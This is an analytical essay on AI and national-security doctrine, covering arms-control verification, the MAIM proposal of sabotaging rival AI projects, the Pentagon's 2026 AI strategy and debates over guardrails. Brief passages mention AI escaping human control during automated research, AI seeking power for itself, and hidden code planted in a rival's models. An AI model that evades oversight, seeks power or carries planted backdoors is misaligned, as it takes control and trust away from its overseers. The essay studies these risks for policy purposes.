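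Early rules can also fail because their drafters misjudge how a weapon will develop. Before the First World War, governments outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres without technically breaking the rule. Maritime law required submarines to surface and give warning before sinking merchant ships, which left the submarines exposed even to lightly armed vessels. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers avoided this problem by prohibiting lasers designed to blind people permanently, whatever their power or construction. For AI, this favours rules about purposes and decisions over rules about particular kinds of software.

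The record of successful early bans is weaker evidence for acting early than it appears. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. Few armed forces had pressing plans for a base on the moon, so low military value may explain the success of that ban better than its early date does. Software that finds hidden missile launchers, or chooses targets faster than an enemy can move them, would be valuable from the start. Acting early might reduce what states give up by limiting such software, but they would still give up a lot.

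Lamberth and Scharre recommend starting with modest measures. One is an agreement on how uncrewed and autonomous vessels should behave near other ships, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Neither navy would have to give up a weapon, and the agreement would address a realistic danger, such as an American captain mistaking a Chinese drone boat's automatic turn for an attack. Early agreements can also provide a basis for later ones, as they did between the United States and the Soviet Union.

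### Talks in which rivals disclose nothing

Kissinger raised a serious objection to his own proposal. "With AI, the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons," he told an audience at MIT, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019). Governments could reveal some nuclear forces and still deter an attack with them, but a secret AI capability may lose its value once a rival knows about it. He also worried that states can't simply "put on the table" an AI capability as they can a conventional or nuclear weapon, Gizmodo reports.

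In 2021 he added that warning a rival about a danger might teach it something it had not yet developed. If American officials explained how AI could corrupt the data in an early-warning system, they might give Beijing a method of attack and a clue to an American weakness. Chinese officials could attend every meeting, take notes and reveal nothing. When the moderator asked Kissinger whether China's leaders were open to such talks, he answered, "I don't know."

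China might prefer to postpone talks on AI until it has caught up. In a 2022 newspaper column reprinted on Issuu, US officials said it was taking this approach to nuclear weapons and would not discuss limits until it had reached parity with the United States and Russia. It has since joined the 2024 and 2026 statements on human control, so it doesn't refuse all discussion of AI, but neither statement required it to reveal a capability.

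Supporters of this position have two replies. *The Age of AI* calls only for each side to know "in general terms" what the other is doing, which should leave room to protect secrets. Allison adds that rivals sometimes gain by informing each other. American engineers developed electronic locks that prevented anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the president's authorisation. Washington had an interest in Moscow adopting an equivalent, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans. Allison uses such shared interests to answer those who call AI talks with China "a fool's errand".

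The replies work for safety practices, red lines and chains of authority, where a state often benefits when its rival understands them. They don't work for capabilities, and hidden capabilities drove the worst-case planning at the start of the argument. Talks would therefore address only part of the problem that Kissinger and his co-authors described. They could still be worth holding, because a long series of meetings gives each side a much better basis than a single meeting for comparing the other's statements with its later exercises and deployments.

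### Checking promises about software

A government also has to decide whether to believe what its rivals tell it. Kissinger and Allison observed that nuclear restraint emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing, and that nobody can count AI systems the way analysts counted missiles. Sullivan made the same point about algorithms, and added that the same model can serve both scientific research and lethal operations. Lamberth and Scharre examined four ways to get around this verification problem.

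| Method | What states would check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive inspection | The software inside a weapon | The owner can change it after the inspectors leave |
| Physical limits | Size, endurance or payload, whatever the software | The limits also catch simple weapons that cause little concern |
| Rules of behaviour | How a ship or drone acts near others | Outsiders can't observe some uses, and an update can change behaviour |
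| Limits on computing | Access to advanced chips and large training runs | People can copy or steal a finished model |

Better technology might make inspection more useful. Devices inside a weapon could alert inspectors to any change in its software, or engineers could build the permitted code into the hardware. But Lamberth and Scharre warn that monitoring could cause alarm, for example if a routine update shortly before a conflict looked like cheating. Limits on computing power also become less effective as programmers learn to get the same results with less of it. Between 2012 and 2021, the computing power needed to reach a given standard of image recognition halved every nine months.

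They also recommended that Washington restrict China's production of advanced chips and keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology. That might slow a rival, but it is denial rather than a shared doctrine. It could also make Beijing less willing to accept inspections, since Chinese officials would have reason to think the inspectors wanted to preserve an American lead.

Sullivan accepts that verification is harder for AI and calls for more innovative approaches than traditional arms control, but this leaves the practical problem unsolved. In the Carnegie Council's *AI & Warfare* (2024), Scharre also urged caution about applying traditional ideas of arms control to AI. His article with Lamberth gives a better answer by showing that some limits have held without formal inspections. Washington and Moscow restrained their deployment of anti-satellite weapons without a formal agreement,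 and they used their own intelligence to check compliance with the 1972 treaty on missile defences. However, a change in targeting software is much harder to see than a missile-defence site.

The verification objection is therefore strong against the "verifiable limits" that *The Age of AI* called for, at least for limits on what software may do. It is weak against several other proposals. A state can review its nuclear fail-safes on its own and benefit even if its rival does nothing. Captains can see whether an uncrewed ship near their own vessels follows agreed rules, and leaders can talk regularly without inspectors.

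Promises of human control are harder to assess. Lamberth and Scharre note that a rival probably couldn't observe restrictions on AI in nuclear command, so neither Washington nor Beijing can readily check the 2024 statement. The statement may hold anyway, because neither government wants to do what it rules out. The understanding on conventional forces that Bessent described in November 2026 is less secure, because a commander who stopped requiring human decisions might gain speed, and the other side might not find out until the fighting had begun.

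## The case for a deterrence doctrine before superintelligence exists

Eric Schmidt, who had joined Kissinger in calling for talks between rivals, later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), a proposal that relies much less on rivals' good faith. His coauthors were Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect rival powers to sabotage any state that seems close to sole control of superintelligence, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They want governments to turn it into an acknowledged system of deterrence while AI projects are still vulnerable, because threats may not work on a state that already has a superintelligence.

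### Why sole control would threaten rivals

A government can tolerate most military disadvantages because it can still retaliate harshly enough to deter an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics of the deterrence proposal, that superintelligence could remove that protection. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could keep inventing weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might eventually be able to neutralise their nuclear forces. Given that risk, American assurances of peaceful use would not satisfy Russia.

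The danger would rise sharply if AI went from helping people do AI research and development to doing it fully autonomously, which Hendrycks and Khoja call an "intelligence recursion". Each generation of AI could then speed up work on the next, so a lead of a few months might become too large for a rival to close. People would supervise this research less closely, so they might also lose control of the system it produced. Even an ally of the leading state would then have reason to want the project stopped.

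Wildeford and Delaney, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, doubt that any state would get so far ahead. They observe in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that Chinese AI was only about six months behind American AI in 2025 and that China could very likely steal a leading model. Nuclear weapons might also survive the arrival of superintelligence. Delaney adds in a later paper, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, that a state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. Even an exotic attack, such as tiny drones jamming missile launchers, could leave dozens of warheads ready to fire.

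Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small gap today may not stay small, because AI that automates AI research could widen it quickly. Most leading AI companies are planning for automated research, and a state can't base its security on the hope that they are wrong. This doesn't show that superintelligence would let one state dominate others, but the case for deterrence may not require that, because a government that thinks domination is plausible already has a motive for sabotage.

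### From espionage to strikes on data centres

MAIM begins with espionage. Intelligence services watch a rival's AI projects, and if they judge that one of them threatens their country's survival, their government can respond with increasingly severe attacks:

1. covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, the long computation that produces a model;
2. open cyberattacks on the project;
3. physical strikes on data centres or their power supply;
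4. broader hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting low gives the target a chance to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough.

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering devastating retaliation. Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, while under MAIM it attacks first to stop an AI project from succeeding. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject the objection that a victim might not know who sabotaged it, since the prospect of sabotage can deter a state regardless of who would carry it out. They compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

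The strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Threats of sabotage would do little to deter a terrorist group with a stolen model, because it has no large data centre to lose. Competitiveness means that states use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, so a government could hold back from a bid for superintelligence without giving up AI's other benefits.

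The first two parts conflict in one respect. Nonproliferation requires laboratories to protect their models from thieves, while MAIM requires them to remain open to foreign spying and sabotage. Delaney's list of policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM includes not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can still see what is happening. Defences that Chinese intelligence can get through may also let in criminals.

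### What a written doctrine would add

Hendrycks and his co-authors say that MAIM already describes the major powers' position, because sabotage is feasible. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories have weak security and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take a developer a long time and slow its research. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on a rival's technology and preparing attacks against it, so they need no new doctrine to do so.

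With a written doctrine, rivals would know what to expect. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to describe the escalation ladder, connect sabotage to specific national security interests, and use talks to clarify which projects would provoke sabotage. States would also avoid hardening their own projects in ways that looked like preparing to seek dominance, and would develop inspections so that they relied less on spies. These proposals consist almost entirely of threats and assurances to rivals. Without them, Hendrycks and Khoja think, the same sabotage would happen with no warning or agreed limits.

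The claim that MAIM already exists is right about the ability to sabotage but doubtful about deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if key decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always "someone who doesn't get the word". A president who has never considered that Beijing might attack a data centre won't hold back for fear of it. Wildeford and Delaney also observe that governments treat training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable.

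Hendrycks and Khoja argue that norms adapt, noting that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But leaders accepted MAD only after Hiroshima and years of nuclear competition. If leaders needed a comparable shock to accept MAIM, the doctrine would come too late to serve its purpose. That is a good reason to explain it early, though an explanation may be less persuasive than a shock.

### Seeing the project and recognising the line

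For the threat to deter, rivals must be able to see a dangerous project and recognise when it has crossed a line. Hendrycks's example of such a line is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, tests the proposal against conditions from the academic literature on deterrence. It concludes that the proposal's main weakness is the lack of a clear line that outsiders can monitor.

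AI research becomes automated gradually, as engineers hand over more of it to improving models, so a developer could advance in small steps, none of which looks serious enough to justify an attack. Ordinary progress also brings the relevant skills, because a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do and often extend a model's abilities after training it, and a foreign intelligence service would have to judge all this from outside.

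MIRI also finds a circular argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which claims that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. A state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't see, but here it would need the threat to get the inspections that reveal them. It could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, but the target would have good reason to resist that as blackmail.

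In the MIRI essay, David Abecassis also warns that a recursion might move too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean days or weeks, and reply that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave time to respond. They say inspections could later allow lines to be drawn earlier, with a wider margin of safety. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has brought down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the first acts of sabotage will make the line clear if talks do not.

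Vague threats can work, but Hendrycks and Khoja's example involves an act everyone would recognise, because engineers know when a power grid fails. A company might not know when its research had become a recursion, and a rival could act on a mistaken report while the company believed it was well short of that point. The target of early sabotage would then learn that its rival was angry, but not what it had to stop.

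MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are easier to observe than automated research, so the limit would be clearer. But governments would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, which Washington and Beijing would probably find harder to accept than a ban on recursion alone.

### Whether sabotage would do enough damage

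Deterrence can work by denial, which persuades a rival that its action will fail, or by punishment, which persuades it that it will suffer for acting even if it succeeds. Sabotaging a data centre is a form of denial, and MIRI doubts that it would be effective enough. A company that discovers a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier saved version. A cyberattack meant to destroy hardware might damage only part of it before someone switches off the power. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, likely affected only 11% of those it could have.

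MIRI's essay also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed AI development, but the essay's author had not seen them stop it, even when players used unrestricted cyberwarfare or physical strikes. There were few games, and their designers had to assume how well sabotage works, so they show that participants found a slowdown plausible, but they don't measure how large it would be.

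RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observed in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that even effective sabotage might not deter a state from racing, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project its rivals destroy. If sabotage can only take away the project, a state might as well continue and hope its project survives. Racing becomes a bad choice only if the attacks cause further losses, which means moving from denial towards punishment and a greater risk of war.

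Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. Threats make methods such as recursion riskier and might steer developers towards safer ones. Protecting a project against sabotage diverts money and effort from research. A rival that hardens its data centres, refuses inspections and ignores repeated warnings also reveals its intentions, after which other states could consider "sober next steps". This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but a weaker one of sabotage as deterrence, because states still face the hard decision when the time runs out. Hendrycks and Khoja don't specify the next steps, which might include the war that the doctrine is meant to avoid.

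Attackers have more powerful options. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden code into American models, or just claim to have done so, and leave the US armed forces unable to trust their own systems. He also considers nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics across the country and set AI development back by years. But Americans would probably see that as a nuclear attack, so the surest methods of sabotage are the hardest to threaten credibly.

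Threats of retaliation might also deter the sabotage itself. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, under which, they say, Washington might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that ambiguous deterrence works. If they are right that it protects the power grid, it could also protect American data centres, which would weaken MAIM.

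### Holding back once a rival complies

A deterrent threat includes a promise that the target will be safe if it complies. A state that expects sabotage whether or not it complies has a strong reason to speed up and hide its work. Under MAIM, Washington would have to believe that slowing down would end the attacks, and Beijing would have to believe that Washington had really slowed down.

The United States could instead promise to build superintelligence without using it against China. Delaney considers how it might make this promise believable, for example by designing its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments or to build a successor without the same safeguard. He doubts that Washington would restrict itself that much, and nobody could enforce the promise once the United States had overwhelming power. He sees more hope in a mutual slowdown, because a China worried enough to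 attack American projects would probably also accept limits on its own. If China sabotaged American laboratories while racing ahead itself, the United States would probably escalate.

A bargain between the two leading AI powers might not satisfy other states. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. They attribute this risk to the race for superintelligence rather than to MAIM. That is partly right, but a doctrine that legitimises attacks on AI projects also gives Russia a justification for such a war.

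Other RAND work puts assurance or protection ahead of sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) draws on Cold War developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry and argues for a more resilient AI ecosystem, which would reduce the damage an attack could do and therefore the temptation to attack. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) MAIM's supporters want projects to remain vulnerable, and would worry that a well-protected project could make an unstoppable bid for dominance.

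*Against racing to AGI* predicts that better hardware and algorithms would make even a successful deterrence regime temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves want it to last only some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. Supporters hope that researchers would use the extra time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that states might instead spend those years building AI that strongly favours its owner and polices rivals, which could make that AI more likely to seek power for itself.

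Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the chain of events, treating China as the attacker for simplicity. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that the whole chain occurs.

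These are one researcher's judgements. His second step counts only delay caused by attacks, so it excludes cases where the threat alone persuaded Washington not to race. The estimate therefore better reflects the chance that sabotage would force a slowdown than the chance that deterrence would work. Whether governments should want MAIM also depends on other judgements, including how bad a nuclear war would be and how likely researchers are to solve alignment without a slowdown.

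### American proposals for a doctrine now

Two American proposals from 2026 also call for doctrine before a major incident, but they would deter different things. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States should deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI. They consulted more than 20 experts, 14 of whom attended a workshop that refined and scored the options. The paper's summary ranks a national AI deterrence strategy first for importance, but the heading of the section on that strategy ranks it tenth.

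They recommend writing this doctrine in two parts. A detailed and largely classified framework would help government agencies decide, for instance, how a response to the theft of a model should differ from one to an attack on a data centre. Responses could include economic sanctions and diplomatic measures. A short public statement, "concise and deliberately less specific", would influence rivals' calculations. Private companies own most of the assets, so the government would also have to say how far it would protect them and what it expected in return.

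Gekker and colleagues argue that setting a deterrence doctrine before a major incident makes threats more credible and leaves room for measured responses. Otherwise officials would have to improvise after an attack, and would run the risks of escalation without having had a chance to prevent the attack. They cite President Biden's October 2024 memorandum as evidence that protecting American AI is already official policy. But President Trump rescinded it in June 2026, as Edwards reported in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. A rival watching that reversal could reasonably wonder how long a new declaration would last.

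The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, takes a more offensive approach. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahmood (2026) concedes that AI might greatly accelerate weapons research with little human involvement in one year or in ten, and treats this uncertainty as a reason to prepare. His strategy aims to keep the government informed about AI, maintain the American lead, deny advanced AI to adversaries and prepare for AI-enabled attacks. It includes tools to "track, assess, and potentially disable" dangerous foreign projects, and would require adversaries to prove through technical verification that they are not using AI to threaten American lives.

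Mahmood's tools resemble MAIM, but he would use them only on adversaries and does not offer them matching proof about American projects. Gekker and colleagues would punish foreign sabotage, which MAIM relies on. Each proposal is defensible as a way to protect Americans, but if the United States adopted both, Chinese planners would see a rival that reserved the right to disable their projects, threatened retaliation if they did the same, and openly sought dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang designed MAIM to prevent that situation.

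### Whether an announcement would restrain rivals or invite sabotage

An early announcement is most likely to restrain rivals when it concerns an act they can recognise and avoid. Model theft fits fairly well. Thieves know they are stealing, and Gekker and colleagues say that the US government can usually identify who was behind major cyber operations, though it often struggles to prove it publicly. A somewhat vague statement can work here because only the punishment is uncertain. With MAIM, rivals would also be unsure which acts are forbidden. Announcing a precise line would encourage them to work just short of it, but if the line were vague, they would have to guess which research might provoke an attack.

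Announcements could also attract attacks. Gekker and colleagues warn that naming AI assets as strategic may reveal their value and vulnerability. The risk is modest for the best-known American laboratories, which foreign intelligence services already target, but larger for suppliers or facilities that rivals have overlooked. If a state declared MAIM as its doctrine, a rival preparing sabotage could also cite that declaration as permission. The doctrine would restrain both sides only if each accepted that the other could act on the same terms, and neither American proposal includes such acceptance.

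There is little evidence on which effect would be stronger. In 2025, MIRI asked why governments had not yet gone beyond export controls and threatened or sabotaged AI projects to stop progress. They may not have believed that superintelligence was near, or they may have feared retaliation. They may also have acted in secret, so the lack of public cases doesn't show that they haven't tried.

There is even less evidence about the people the doctrine would have to persuade. Most of the published debate is among American researchers, who have to infer what Chinese leaders think. Delaney notes that influential figures in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If so, they may see no reason to threaten an American project, and may interpret an American warning about a Chinese project as an excuse to hold China back.

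Nobody has published good measurements of how long a sabotaged project would take to recover. A laboratory could learn something about this by corrupting one of its own training runs and timing the repair. It would be much harder to find out in advance whether Beijing would treat an attack on a data centre as a warning or as the start of a war.

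## The case for adopting AI quickly and letting doctrine follow use

Supporters of quick adoption want doctrine to follow use. They expect armed forces to learn what AI is good for by giving it to analysts, planners and combat units. Kissinger and Hendrycks wanted governments to settle important parts of doctrine before anyone had much experience with AI. Supporters of quick adoption think doctrine written that early will misjudge the technology and slow down the people best placed to correct the mistake. The Pentagon has acted on much of this view since January 2026.

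### Why use might have to come first

People tend to judge a new tool by the work they already do. Richard Danzig, secretary of the navy under President Clinton, gives an example in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025. When IBM introduced the personal computer, the law firm where he worked thought it would be great for word processing. He sees the same habit in armed forces that want AI to assist a pilot or an analyst. One of his interviewers, Teddy Collins, had seen it while helping to write Biden's 2024 memorandum. Defence and intelligence officials would tell Collins that AI was a very big deal, then predict that it might speed up one existing process by 30%.

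A staff officer who thought this way would write doctrine for the old process. For example, the rules might require an analyst to check every satellite photograph that the software flags. That would work for a program that sorts photographs, but not for a later one that compares thousands of images with radio intercepts and shipping records and reports only a conclusion, because there would be no single photograph to check. Units would have to ignore the rule or wait for someone to rewrite it before using the new program.

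Delay in deploying AI could also do more harm than a slow start in developing it. According to estimates in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, Chinese open models trail the best American ones by three to seven months, while armed forces need years to turn AI into an advantage in battle. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that once a rival's models are good enough, the outcome depends on how fast it deploys them, what operational data it has and how willing it is to use them in real work. By that reasoning, the United States could have better models and still fall behind. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, Emil Michael, thinks the department has historically under-deployed AI.

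Military tradition gives some support to adopting AI first and writing doctrine later, since the British doctrine manual also puts experience before doctrine. But in the manual that experience comes from experiments, which a force can run with a few units and then abandon, while giving a system to everyone is much harder to undo.

### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, turned much of this view into orders with its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a six-page memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth described military AI as a race and directed the department to become an "AI-first" force in all its parts. He wanted it to experiment with the leading American models, remove bureaucratic barriers, and exploit American strengths such as computing power and two decades of combat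 data. He also ordered seven "pace-setting projects":

- Swarm Forge brings elite combat units together with technology developers to find and test new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, for managing battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target.
- Ender's Foundry improves AI-enabled simulations.
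- Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant is meant to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results".
- GenAI.mil gives the department's three million civilian and military personnel direct access to leading American models, at all levels of classification.
- Enterprise Agents works out how to deploy AI agents in the department's administrative work.

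Project Grant is the closest of these to strategic doctrine, but Hegseth did not explain what kind of pressure he meant. He may have meant that American forces would act, watch how a rival responds and adjust. This would apply learning by use to deterrence, and the rival might not realise it was part of an experiment.

Each project had only six months to give users a first demonstration, and each military department, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to pick at least three projects of its own to follow the first seven. Hegseth also wanted suppliers to make their newest models available to the forces within 30 days of public release. "Speed wins; speed dominates," he said of the team responsible for this, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

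He did expect this to produce new ideas about how to fight. Every service chief and combatant commander had to appoint someone to develop AI capabilities and warfighting concepts together, and an officer on the Joint Staff was to report to him on the concepts every quarter. Exercises that made no meaningful use of AI could lose funding. However, he set no new limits on what AI may do in war, and he made no threats or assurances to rivals. He told officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free of company policies that might restrict lawful military applications.

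That policy was soon tested when the AI company Anthropic refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Hegseth's side can reasonably argue that a supplier should not decide how an elected government fights. But the government had left "appropriate" human judgement undefined since 2012, which made it more likely that somebody else would try to set the limits.

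The memo is ambiguous about testing. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" with data sharing, contracting and hiring in a sentence about eliminating "blockers". He may have wanted faster testing, or less of it. He set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. He did not mention Directive 3000.09, whose senior reviews are department policy rather than statute, so it is unclear whether the board could waive them. Congress has kept some control. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's paper for programme managers, considers Hegseth's demand for wartime speed alongside binding requirements in the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year.

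Hegseth justified the approach by asserting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He gave no evidence for this, and it can hardly be true of every use. Frequent mistakes by an assistant that drafts supply requests would do far less harm than frequent mistakes by software that commanders use to judge whether an approaching aircraft is hostile.

His plan for learning also has two weaknesses. First, he did not ask for a count of errors or near misses, and a programme leader who must show progress every month has little reason to volunteer one. He asked for measures of how fast the department deploys AI, how much people use it and what effect it has on missions, and he meant future funding to depend mainly on use and effect. Second, with a 30-day target for new models, a new model may replace a system a few months after a crew has learned how it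 behaves, and part of what they learned may no longer apply. Doctrine based on that experience could then be out of date for much the same reason as doctrine written before the systems were used.

Hegseth addressed one risk of moving fast by telling programme managers to build systems from separately replaceable components, so that a poor choice of model need not mean scrapping the whole system. This is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. It works for software, but replacing a component does not undo a staff's habit of trusting the machine or a rival's reaction to a new weapon.

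A lack of doctrine may even slow adoption. Estes told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's main obstacle is turning prototypes into systems that people trust in operations. He listed clear authorities, human accountability and the means to audit a system among the things missing, and the first two are largely matters of doctrine. A captain who does not know whether she may act on an AI's recommendation will probably ask her superiors, losing the time the software saved.

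### Danzig's narrower case for urgency

Danzig makes a more limited argument about software, which does not assume that speed is always better. AI can automate the search for flaws in a program, which helps both defenders who want to repair them and attackers who want to exploit them. Rivals soon get access to a new model or build something comparable, but whoever uses it first briefly has an advantage that Danzig calls "significant but perishable".

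The first user can use that time to search its own systems and repair the flaws before an attacker finds them. It can also plant hidden means of attack in an opponent's systems to deter an attack. The advantage shrinks once the opponent runs a similar model and finds and closes its own flaws. Danzig adds that this holds whether attack or defence proves stronger in the long run, so a government does not have to settle that debate before it acts.

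Later assessments mostly support Danzig on urgency. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges every business that uses software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. In *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, Galvin (2026) reports that the US National Academies expect the danger to rise at first but think investment and coordination could eventually leave defenders better off. By 2026, however, finding flaws was no longer what held defenders back, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. They were short of people to confirm the flaws and maintain the software, and organisations struggled to install all the repairs. A navy that found 10,000 flaws in a week and repaired 500 would gain much less than Danzig's argument suggests, and an attacker would need only one of those left.

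Danzig thinks action need not wait for good predictions, because none are available. Someone in 1500, he says, could not have foreseen what the move from feudalism to capitalism would do to families, cities and states over the next two centuries. AI may bring changes on that scale in less than a decade. He therefore focuses on one small area, cybersecurity, that he thinks people can already map. He also recommends broader steps that should be useful whatever happens: more experts in senior posts, a working knowledge of AI among ordinary officers, and closer relations with the companies that build it.

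Danzig also warns against putting off a good measure in the hope of a perfect one. In the 1990s, as under secretary of the navy, he wanted to vaccinate some troops against anthrax. Some members of the Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat, until the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg helped him persuade them that such a vaccine was a fantasy. Danzig thinks people make a similar mistake when they do little before artificial general intelligence arrives because they expect it to change everything. He expects progress to be "spiky", fast in some skills and slow in others.

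This reasoning is convincing for repairs, training and expertise, which threaten nobody and waste little if the forecasts are wrong. It is less convincing for planting attacks in a rival's systems. Hidden code cannot deter a government that does not know about it, but a government that is told will look for the code and try to remove it. If Chinese engineers found it by accident in a power station, they could not easily tell whether Washington had placed it there as a deterrent or in preparation for war. Danzig himself acknowledges that the victim of a cyberattack by an AI system may not know whether it is a deliberate attack, a malfunction or something like an escape from a biological laboratory. Officials would need to have thought about their response beforehand, and using AI to patch software gives them no practice in doing that.

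### Whether acceleration is itself a strategy

The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* (March 2026) summarises a closed-door debate at Harvard, in which two teams of students argued over whether the Trump administration's AI policy was sufficient to protect national security. The teams took that policy to be the January memo, the 2025 AI Action Plan and two executive orders. The organisers assigned the sides, so the debate shows how the arguments fit together rather than what informed people believe.

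The team defending the policy argued that falling behind technologically was the greatest danger and that being first was the best deterrent. It said the United States should not slow down while Congress worked out suitable laws, and that an imperfect strategy now was better than a perfect one later. The other team replied that speed produces security only when a government has also decided who may do what, what its forces need and where the supplies will come from. It doubted that electricity and computing power would keep up with demand, and warned that wider access to AI would help people build chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Both teams accepted that fast development was crucial.

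The students also disagreed about the role of AI companies. One side argued that makers of rifles and artillery have no veto over how soldiers use them, and that AI companies should have none either. The other held that the armed forces must build the laws of war into AI systems, through purchasing requirements or direct control, because no person is in the loop once a bullet has left the gun. They reached no consensus, but the summary concludes that acceleration can succeed only if the government's ability to manage AI grows with it.

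In the British definition of strategy as ends, ways and means, acceleration is a way. The administration names dominance as its end, but dominance could mean deterring an attack on Taiwan, winning a war over it or selling more American software. Each would call for different forces, so a commander told only to move faster does not know which to prepare for.

The country that adopts AI fastest may not end up ahead. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, assumes that AI accidents will be a normal part of life and works through scenarios in which they harm some countries more than others. A modest advantage in coping with failures could compound into a decisive lead. These are scenarios, not measurements, but they are a reason to doubt that a cautious country must fall behind. An air force that grounds its drones for three months after every serious accident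 may end up with less useful experience than one that started later and had fewer accidents.

### President Trump's reasons for resisting guardrails

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and other technology leaders joined him in calling for more government oversight. By 14 September Trump had objected for the third time in three days, according to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026). His main reason was competition with China. *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports his claims that limits could let China overtake the United States and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026), from the conservative outlet Townhall, quotes him telling reporters,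 "Whoever wins AI wins." It also reports his claims that critics were raising dangers that would not happen and that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

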